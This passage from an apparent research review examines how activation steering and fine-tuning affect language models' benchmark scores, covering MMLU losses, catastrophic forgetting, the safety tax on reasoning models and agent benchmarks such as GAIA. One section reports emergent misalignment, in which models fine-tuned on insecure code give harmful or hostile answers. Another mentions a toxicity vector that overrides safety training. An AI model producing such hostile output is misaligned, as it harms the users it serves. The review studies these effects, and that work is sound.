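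Eleven models were tested on 2,000 MMLU questions, with the most probable of the four letters taken as the answer. For ρ between −0.2 and 0.2, no model lost more than 2.25 points, and nine of the 11 lost less than one. The range was then doubled to find where damage begins. The table gives the change in percentage points for four of the models.

| Model | Baseline | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
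|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68.9% | −5.20 | −2.15 | +0.05 | −1.30 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 56.4% | −4.65 | −1.85 | −2.25 | −4.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.9% | −2.85 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 79.1% | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.40 |

The vectors had an effect even though they left MMLU unchanged. Answers to a questionnaire on moral values shifted in proportion to ρ in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern.

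Steering generally lowered scores less in models fine-tuned to follow instructions than in their base versions, which have had only the initial training on text. Yu and colleagues suggest that such fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations more redundant, so that a push in one direction disturbs them less. But they picked the steering layer separately for each model, using layer 3 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and layer 18 for its base version, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

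### Steering strength

Most studies that vary steering strength find that scores change little at low strengths and drop steeply at higher ones. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of building a vector on Gemma-2-2B. With all four, scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro (a harder version with up to ten options per question) stayed close to the baseline below a strength of 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and ended near zero. Since scores fell this way with every method, a better vector may not remove the need to limit the strength.

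Mild steering can even raise scores when it is meant to improve reasoning. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) raised the strength from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Accuracy on school mathematics and common-sense questions rose at first, then began to fall at the highest setting. Soo and colleagues also saw slightly higher MMLU-Pro scores at low strengths with three of their methods, and compared this to how small amounts of noise can improve a model. They used only ten questions per category, so chance could explain the gains equally well.

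Differences in steering strength probably account for much of the gap between the small and large estimates, because researchers chose the strength in different ways. Panickssery and colleagues kept it low enough to preserve the quality of the text. Yu and colleagues capped their main range at 0.2 because MMLU scores held up there, so the small losses within that range partly reflect that choice. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's recommended setting. A coherence score of 2.24 out of 5 suggests that this setting was past the point where the 8B model's text breaks down. A weaker setting might have produced the styles with smaller losses, but a test of one strength can't show whether it would.

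### The direction of the vector

Some steering vectors do more damage than others at the same nominal strength. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models on summarization tasks. In Llama 8B, a vector for toxic language made the summaries much worse at strengths above 1, while a sentiment vector did little harm up to 1.5. They attribute the steeper decline to the model's safety training, which the toxicity vector has to override. The two vectors may also differ in length, in which case the same nominal strength would change the model's activations by different amounts.

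The styles that Sprejer and colleagues tested fit a similar explanation. Unsteered exam answers were already professional, analytical and diplomatic, scoring at least 3.9 out of 5 on those qualities, and steering towards "diplomatic" changed the style and lowered exam scores only a little. Unsteered answers scored only about 1 for humour and emotion, so steering had to move the model much further from how it normally answers an exam question. Auto Steer also chooses the features and their values separately for each request, so it may have intervened more strongly for humour and emotion.

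A vector can also do harm by acting on text that needs no correction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B instructions to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. They compared three methods:

- Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token.
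- Target steering acts only on tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a threshold, and moves each of them to a set point on the right side.
- Mirror steering also acts only on those tokens, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from the threshold.

The table shows how well each method restored the target behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100, and MMLU accuracy at the same settings. Without steering, the honesty score was 24, the compassion score was 25 and MMLU accuracy was 82.2%.

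| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Target steering lowered the score by 16 points with the honesty vector but by only 4 with the compassion vector. Herbster and colleagues explain that neutral text, such as an exam question, falls on the "dishonest" side of the honesty threshold in this model. The method therefore strongly steered tokens that had nothing to do with honesty. Mirror steering barely moves tokens near the threshold, so it lowered the score less.

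Mirror steering was also the least effective method for both targets, so part of its advantage on MMLU may come from steering less. A fair comparison would tune all three methods to the same honesty score before measuring accuracy. The same problem affects a comparison by Yu and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vectors built from sparse-autoencoder features lowered scores by about 3.4 points at ρ = ±0.2, while the ordinary moral vectors lowered them by 0.6 or less. But the sparse-autoencoder vectors also generally had a stronger effect on the moral questionnaire.

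These results also weaken the case for using coherence in place of an accuracy test. Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level, but MMLU scores still fell by up to 16 points.

### Letter probabilities and written answers

Steering has few opportunities to hurt performance when a test only measures the probability of an answer letter. Yu and colleagues changed the activations only at the last token of the prompt, so the model had already processed the question unsteered. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector only to tokens after the prompt, and a test that ends at the answer letter has few of these. When a model writes out its reasoning, steering can affect every new token, and small changes can build up into a wrong argument.

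A written answer can also fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In the experiment by Soo and colleagues, strong steering brought scores close to zero, although random guessing would get 25% on MMLU. A model that had only lost knowledge would still pick some correct letters, so scores far below chance suggest that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Soo and colleagues describe the text at steering strengths above 150 as absurdly incoherent.

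Sprejer and colleagues found that responses with coherence scores near 1 were right 30 to 35% of the time, while those with a score of 5 were right 70 to 90% of the time. They conclude that steering disrupts the computations behind accurate reasoning. Some of the difference in accuracy arises because they marked untagged answers wrong.

Another of their results suggests that much of the knowledge survived steering. When they steered the 8B model to be "educational" and also asked for that style in the prompt, accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 24.7% for steering alone. The instruction could not have restored lost facts, so it more likely helped the steered model produce a readable answer. For a user, the model still fails if it retains knowledge but cannot express it.

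Exam scores based on letter probabilities miss errors like those Braun and colleagues saw in steered summaries. As steering strength rose, the models first invented facts that suited the target, especially when steered for sentiment, and at higher strengths they repeated words. A model that had only begun to invent facts could still pick the correct letter on an exam.

Answer format cannot explain the whole gap. Sprejer et al. used the same format for every style, yet the 8B model's losses ranged from about 3 points to more than 40. Measuring the effect of format directly would require steering one model with one vector at one strength and scoring the same questions in both formats. Sprejer et al., Panickssery et al. and Yu et al. did not do this.

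### How the target relates to the test

Steering can also lower a score because the target behaviour conflicts with what the test requires. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) aimed to get models to judge arguments by their logic alone. Language models, like people, tend to accept invalid arguments with true conclusions, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers."

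Maraia and colleagues paired such arguments with abstract versions that use letters in place of the content words. They then trained small networks to look at a model's activations on an ordinary argument and predict what the activations would have been on an abstract one. During steering, they blended the prediction into the original:

h' = (1 − α)h + αĥ

where ĥ is the predicted abstract activation. This differs from adding a vector, because it removes part of what was there. At α = 0.5, half of the original activation is gone. In practice, α rises gradually from zero to its full value over the course of the argument.

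Across six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the method raised a score that combines accuracy with resistance to being swayed by believable conclusions from 58.1 to 97.0 in English. Maraia and colleagues expected it to reduce factual knowledge, since they were suppressing the meaning of words, and they tested for this on a multilingual version of MMLU. Steering lowered scores more in factual subjects, such as geography, biology and world history, than in abstract algebra and formal logic.

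This result was predicted from the way the method works, which makes it better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards. But the difference may also arise because models of this size often score lower on abstract algebra than on geography, and a model that starts closer to the 25% expected from guessing has fewer points to lose. Comparing subjects with similar baseline scores would show how much of the difference comes from suppressing content.

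The same vector might therefore look harmless on a logic test and damaging on a history test. Maraia and colleagues suggest switching it on only for logical problems, but developers would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

### What a flat average can hide

A serious loss in a few of MMLU's subjects barely affects the average. If all subjects were the same size, and steering lowered a model's score by 25 points in five of them and left the others unchanged, its average would fall by only 2.2 points. That is within the range that Yu and colleagues describe as preserving capability. Their sample of 2,000 questions is also too small to reliably detect such a loss within a subject. It amounts to about 35 questions per subject, so an unpaired comparison within one subject would have a margin of error of more than 20 points.

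Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in an average, so the net change in accuracy can understate how much steering altered a model's behaviour. Suppose steering turns 100 of 2,000 answers from right to wrong and 95 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.25 percentage points, although almost one answer in ten has changed. *ChainSearch* (2026) found changes in both directions on an artificial task in which models work through arithmetic steps and can backtrack. It tested each way of steering on 512 problems, with and without the vector, and counted gains and losses separately. Steering at more points in the solution changed more outcomes, but mostly by making them worse.

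Scores can also stay flat under steering because they were already near chance and had little room to fall. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 26.5% without steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The base version scored 76.3% in another of their tests, so the low figure probably reflects a problem with the test format. The instruction-tuned model's steady score therefore can't show whether its abilities survived steering, which leaves 10 informative models out of 11. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes scores on MMLU and a trivia test as "virtually unchanged" in six models, but one of them had an MMLU baseline of 22.0%, also near chance. The paper puts the largest change for each model at "typically below 5%", but a loss of 4 or 5 points would matter in many applications.

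### Reasoning models and harder tests

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and a steering vector can change both how much they reason and how well. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to answer directly, then steered it towards reasoning. It tested the model on GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA (difficult science questions) and BBH (a mixed set of reasoning problems). Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens written.

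| Test | Direct answer | Direct answer with steering | Prompted to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.8%, 66 tokens | 74.8%, 651 tokens | 77.4%, 694 tokens |
| GPQA | 34.3%, 105 tokens | 41.4%, 3,742 tokens | 42.9%, 3,573 tokens |
| BBH | 41.6%, 26 tokens | 96.4%, 294 tokens | 98.4%, 495 tokens |

The steering here was meant to improve reasoning, so the gains are not side effects. They do show how much accuracy a model could lose if a vector for something else, such as concision, made it skip its reasoning steps. On GSM8K, steering doubled accuracy without adding any knowledge, and it never did better than a prompt asking the model to reason. Studies of steered reasoning models should therefore report answer length alongside accuracy.

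The same kind of steering can help one reasoning model and harm another. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) looked for "personas", such as an interpreter, in the activations of four models as they reasoned. It then steered each model, paragraph by paragraph, towards or away from the personas that best predicted its success. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.8 to 4.4 points in three of the models, including a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning.

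Some evidence from competition mathematics suggests that steering can help beyond its target. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) trained a steering vector together with each of four small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) during reinforcement learning, then compared each trained model with the vector on and off. It counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. The vector added 3.7 to 4.7 points on competition mathematics and 1.7 to 3.1 points on tests unlike the training data. Because these models learned with the vector in place, switching it off may hurt them in a way that would not apply to a model trained without one.

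Reasoning may also reduce the harm steering does to performance if the reasoning itself is not steered. *TrustMI* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-9B to change how far it trusts its users, and measured its performance on harmless tool-use tasks. At a strength of −2, the score fell by 14.6 points when the model acted immediately (from 68.6% to 54.0%) and by 5.0 points when it could think first (from 73.7% to 68.7%). The thinking was not steered, so the model could work out what to do before the vector affected its actions. The experiment also raised the output limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens when thinking was on, which may have contributed to the smaller loss.

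## What fine-tuning does to knowledge and reasoning scores

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on one task while lowering its scores on others. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training badly damages abilities the model already had. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning cut general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points, while other experiments found almost no loss. Researchers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning is inherently prone to forgetting or whether many experimenters trained their models too aggressively.

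### Lost knowledge and unexpressed knowledge

As with steering, a fine-tuned model may score lower because it no longer expresses knowledge it still has. For instance, training may have taught it to use a new answer format or to answer without writing out its steps. *SFT-as-Context* gives the example of MathIF, a test that adds a rule to a mathematics problem, such as using only lowercase letters. A fine-tuned model can solve the problem and still fail because it no longer follows the rule.

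Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found a similar split when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the US bar exam. Its MMLU score barely moved, from 71.8% to 71.6%. Its score on MATH, which consists of competition problems, fell from 72.3% to 52.9%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as those about length and format, fell from 73.3% to 50.4%. MMLU required a choice between fixed options, while the other two tests required written responses. The tests also measure different abilities, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Joshi and colleagues suggest giving models multiple-choice versions of the written tests, which would help separate lost knowledge from trouble expressing it.

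*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. Its similarity score is 1 when the same paragraphs remain neighbours in activation space. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, in models with similar accuracy on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning therefore changed more than the answer format, though this doesn't necessarily mean the model forgot any facts.

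### Learning rate, training length and LoRA rank

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, has a large effect on forgetting. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools, then tested it on six general benchmarks. Before training, it scored 41.2% on the tool task and averaged 65.0% on the benchmarks. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and 64 examples per step, it reached 67.4% on the tool task but fell to 54.3% on the benchmarks. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 16 examples per step, it scored 66.3% on the tool task, about one point lower, and 63.5% on the benchmarks, about nine points higher.

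*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the same pattern for training on mathematics. The IFEval score fell from 73.9% before training to 54.4% after. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter raised the score after training to 68.9% and lowered scores on two competition mathematics tests by less than a point.

A lower learning rate does not always help. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base scored 61.8% on MMLU-Pro before training. One epoch, or pass through the training data, raised the score to 69.3% at the higher of two learning rates and lowered it to 58.6% at the lower one. A second epoch at the lower rate raised it to 69.4%. The early drop may have come from stopping when the model had only half learned a new way of answering. The IFEval score did not recover in the same way. It was 64.2% before training and 41.6% after the second epoch.

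Training for fewer epochs does not reliably prevent catastrophic forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that forgetting began early in training when the learning rate was too high. At low learning rates, a third epoch on chemistry questions brought a modest gain with little extra forgetting.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes small learning rates, early stopping and LoRA as implicit limits on how far fine-tuning moves a model. LoRA's rank limits the number of independent directions in its correction to a weight matrix, but not the correction's size. A rank-8 correction trained at a high learning rate could therefore cause more forgetting than a rank-64 correction trained at a low one. At the same learning rate, more forgetting seems likely with a higher rank, because training has more ways to disturb existing abilities. These experiments do not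 measure that effect, and Joshi and colleagues leave low-rank fine-tuning to future work.

### RL's Razor and the distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far a model's behaviour on the new task moves from that of the original model. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) · log[π₀(y|x)/π(y|x)]

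Here x is a prompt and y is a possible response. π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives that response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model does. The sum covers all possible responses, and the researchers average it over prompts from the new task.

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows when the fine-tuned model rarely gives responses that the original gave often. Suppose the correct answer to a question can be worded in two ways, and the original model uses each half the time. If the fine-tuned model uses one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. If it uses one 99% of the time, the divergence is 1.61, about three times as large, even though the model always answers correctly in both cases.

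Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The supervised models learned to imitate written answers, from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The reinforcement-learning models received a reward for each correct answer, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and six older tests, including MMLU. As the new skill improved, scores on the older tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

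Across these language models, a curve based on KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The fit was closer, at 96%, in a small image network that the researchers could train hundreds of times. That network learned to answer with any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. The researchers measured its forgetting on pictures of clothing. The size of the weight changes explained only 34 to 58% of the variation in forgetting.

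The small network also allowed a more direct test. For each picture, the researchers calculated which mix of correct labels was closest to the original network's answers, then used those labels for supervised training. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. At least in this setting, the advantage of reinforcement learning came from keeping the network close to the original.

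Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model because it trains on answers that the model itself produces (on-policy training). The smallest change that makes a model always right is to discard its wrong answers and rescale the probabilities of the right ones. If the model was right with probability p, this change has size −log p, or 0.69 for a model that was right half the time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges on the closest model that is always right. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), and assumes a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack, so it explains the tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

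Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it trains on the model's own answers and penalises wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two features separately on chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used both good and bad answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch. Using only answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, which is hard to explain if forgetting depends only on how close the training data are to that model.

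### The reply from better-tuned supervised fine-tuning

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers have blamed supervised fine-tuning for damage that comes from their choice of settings. They repeated experiments from *Retaining by Doing* on two Llama models, then changed only the learning rate and the number of examples per step. In each experiment, the new task was one of six tests, and the other five measured forgetting. The table gives the change in score on the new task, then the average change on the other five, in percentage points. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt.

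| Model and new task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

In the first row, gentler settings turned a 33-point loss into a gain of about half a point, and the model also learned more. GRPO still caused less forgetting in both experiments with the smaller model. All these figures are averages over three training seeds. The difference in forgetting between the two supervised columns is far larger than the variation between seeds, but their difference on the new task is much smaller and in some rows not far above that variation.

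Joshi and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen the correct answer guides the model's own attempts. They tried 21 combinations of settings for supervised fine-tuning and 42 for self-distillation. For each method, they chose the settings with the best sum of the gain on the new task and the change on nine older abilities. When the new task was chemistry, supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points on it and lost 1.4 on the older abilities, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. Choosing by the chemistry score alone would have added 2.2 points to the supervised model's gain and 7.1 points to its loss.

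Self-distillation did better than supervised fine-tuning on the bar exam, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, compared with a gain of 23.3 and a loss of 9.9. When Joshi and colleagues limited the loss to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning only 7.3. Self-distillation also worked well over a wider range of learning rates, which matters to developers who can test only a few settings.

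### What remains in dispute

Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the experiments in *RL's Razor*. Poor tuning can't easily explain those results, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and four batch sizes, and compared the best trade-offs. The two studies conflict on chemistry. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters could reach high accuracy on the chemistry task only by forgetting a lot. Joshi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same chemistry questions, with settings within the range already tried, and it lost 1.4 points. Some of the older tests differed between the studies, and the written answers used for training may have differed too. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting reported in a later paper on self-distillation, which shares some researchers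 with *RL's Razor*, and do not know why.

The two studies could both be right about how distance from the original model affects forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that the size of weight changes did not separate the harmful runs from the harmless ones, which agrees with *RL's Razor*. A low learning rate may prevent forgetting because it keeps the model's behaviour close to the original. Measuring KL divergence in both sets of runs would be a good test of this explanation.

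A simple mathematical model in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) may explain how the two accounts fit together. It represents a language model as a mixture of one old behaviour and one new one. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the new behaviour alone eventually drives the probability of the old one to zero, because nothing in the training data rewards keeping it. This result applies to training that runs to its end, but with gentle settings, a real model's training may stop long before then.

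How much a model forgets also depends on the source of its training answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on answers written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B forgot much more than Qwen3-14B-Base, which comes from the same family as the teacher. The supervised Qwen model also beat its reinforcement-learning counterparts on GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions are unlike its training data.

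Reinforcement learning can cause substantial forgetting too. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, on five tasks in a row. Its average on 11 other benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning and to between 50.9% and 53.1% with three standard forms of reinforcement learning. GRPO, one form of reinforcement learning, raised the score on a visual mathematics test from 56.9% to 65.1% but lowered the score on questions about everyday photographs from 68.2% to 47.6%. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found little forgetting when agents trained in several environments in turn, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained only in a grid-world game fell from 28.6% to 10.3% on a shopping task.

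Luo and colleagues also dispute the measure of distance in *RL's Razor*, which is KL divergence on the new task. They argue that forgetting depends on how much the model's behaviour changes on the old tasks, and that the change on the new task is a useful substitute only when the tasks are similar. In their experiments, penalising KL divergence on the new task slowed learning without reliably reducing forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used the new task because a general-purpose model has too many old tasks to measure. Their measure is easier to use, but it may miss damage to abilities that have little in common with the training data.

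### The safety tax on reasoning models

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can reduce its reasoning scores, a side effect that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the "safety tax". In *Safety Tax*, they fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One of their two datasets, DirectRefusal, pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning written for each question. The harmful score in the table is the percentage of 1,000 harmful test prompts that received a harmful answer.

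| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. The SafeChain loss is also less certain, because its 10-point drop on AIME amounts to three of 30 questions.

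DirectRefusal may have taught the model to cut its reasoning short. Every training example showed a short, fixed line of reasoning, and a model that reasoned this briefly about mathematics would do badly even if its knowledge were intact. Comparing the length of its reasoning before and after training would help check this. Huang and colleagues also trained for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005, which caused heavy forgetting in some of the experiments by Joshi and colleagues. Fewer epochs or a lower learning rate might have reduced the drop in reasoning scores. Training on 1,000 harmless examples with the same short reasoning would show how much of the drop came from the safety content.

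The trade-off varied between models. After training on SafeChain, a version of DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its harmful score fell from 50.7 to 42.1. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost less because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model, which fits the idea that training data close to a model's own behaviour does less damage. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA, and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5.

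Later work disagrees about whether the tax is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance and says that a slight loss remains even with methods designed to reduce it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, so the tax is zero if performance holds steady or improves. The second definition is better because it allows experiments to test whether the tax is avoidable. *SAVeR²* tries to avoid the tax by applying reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to training examples of moderate difficulty.

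*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other attempts to preserve reasoning during safety training, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites work in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' finding, but the two results may be compatible because DirectRefusal's reasoning was fixed as well as short. Safety training can also reduce an agent's ability to use tools, which reasoning tests like these do not measure.

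### Mixed effects from training on tool use

Fine-tuning can raise a model's scores on some general benchmarks and lower them on others. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on examples of assistants using software tools. They compared four datasets, including their own, with 7,000 examples from each. Most of the datasets raised scores on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). All four lowered scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

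Shi, Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning to use tools strengthens reasoning but weakens knowledge somewhat. The scores fit that conclusion, but the division of the tests into knowledge and reasoning is debatable. Science questions require knowledge too, and continuing a passage is not obviously a harder reasoning task than answering a question about everyday life. They also started from a base model, which has had little practice at following instructions. Any training that taught it to write complete answers might have produced some of the gain on GSM8K, and training on a matched set of ordinary conversations would show how much.

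The paper's own dataset gave the best score on all five tests. Its examples involved more varied tools and longer chains of dependent steps, so the choice of data can affect how much scores fall even when the number of examples and the target behaviour stay the same.

Effects can also differ within a single benchmark. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics problems, and reported MMLU-Pro results by subject. The score fell by 12% in engineering and by more than 5% in physics and chemistry, but by less than 1% in history, business and mathematics itself. A simple average over the 14 subjects gives a fall of 2.7%, which greatly understates the loss in engineering.

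### A loss too small to detect

An experiment on insecure code illustrates why small changes in benchmark scores need careful reporting. Fine-tuning a model to write code with security flaws can make it give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested whether such training also damages general ability. It compared the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained in the same way on secure code. Most of these models are much larger than those in other experiments on forgetting.

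The test used four MMLU questions from each of the 57 subjects, 228 in all, and each question was asked ten times. Badly formatted answers counted as wrong, but every fine-tuned model gave a valid letter every time, so a change of format can't explain the scores. Models were compared question by question, and confidence intervals for the differences were calculated by repeatedly resampling the questions.

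GPT-4o and Qwen3 each scored about 2.3 points lower after training on insecure code, with 95% intervals that included zero. Qwen3.5 scored slightly higher. Costa and Vicente therefore report no statistically detectable loss in any of the four models. They do not say that there was no loss. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no change, but it may be equally compatible with a loss large enough to matter.

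A drop of 2.3 points on 228 questions is about five extra wrong answers. If, for example, 5% of a model's answers switched between right and wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.9 points, and the interval would run from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 0.6. Asking each question more times would barely narrow the interval if the model nearly always repeats its answers, as these models mostly did.

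To show that a loss is small, a researcher has to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and then check that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. If the limit is 2 points, 5% of answers change and there is no true loss, a test needs about 980 questions to have an 80% chance of passing this check. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so researchers who need to rule out a small loss can use a larger sample.

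Adding more MMLU questions would still miss some kinds of damage. Costa and Vicente asked for a single letter with no written reasoning. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, scores on tests with fixed answers changed least, falling by 3 to 8 points at the highest learning rate, while scores on tests with written responses fell by 20 to 49 points. Costa and Vicente also ran a simple test of instruction following, in which GPT-4o had to look up numbers in a table, and all three versions of the model answered perfectly. A test of written mathematics or code would be more likely to expose a loss of reasoning ability.

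## What steering and fine-tuning do to agents' task performance

An agent has to choose a tool, write a valid command, read the result and decide what to do next, often many times in a row. Steering or fine-tuning can disrupt any of these steps without changing the model's MMLU score. Researchers have studied these disruptions much less than effects on exam performance, and several of the experiments count tool calls or refusals rather than completed tasks.

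### GAIA and its substitutes

GAIA has 466 questions based on everyday tasks. According to *AIOS* (2024), an agent may have to search the web and work with PDFs, spreadsheets, images, videos and audio. The benchmark leaves out more complex web actions, such as uploading a file or posting a comment.

The validation set has 165 questions with public answers, divided into three levels. As Mustahsan and colleagues describe them, the 53 questions at Level 1 take up to five steps and at most one tool, the 86 at Level 2 take five to ten steps and several tools, and the 26 at Level 3 may take any number of steps and tools.

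Each question has a single correct answer, usually a number, a few words or a short list. *GAIA* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a program that compares the agent's answer with the correct one and ignores small differences in formatting. An agent that completes nine steps and gets the tenth wrong therefore gets no credit for the question. A model steered to be chatty could also lose points by putting a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

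Most research on side effects uses agents much weaker than the top entry on the official GAIA leaderboard. One example is the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that averaged 41.6% in a study by Zhu and colleagues. The top entry for GAIA's private test questions, dated June 3, 2026, combined four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It scored 93.4% overall, with 97.9% at Level 1, 91.8% at Level 2 and 87.8% at Level 3. Its usual score may be lower, because the leaderboard shows only each system's best run and repeated runs of one agent can differ by several points.

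Some GAIA scores, including ones in *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), use Pass@N, which counts a question as solved if any of N attempts is right. Pass@N is a poor measure of side effects because it hides a loss of reliability. If steering lowers an agent's chance of success on a question from 90% to 70%, its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts falls only from 99.9% to 97.3%.

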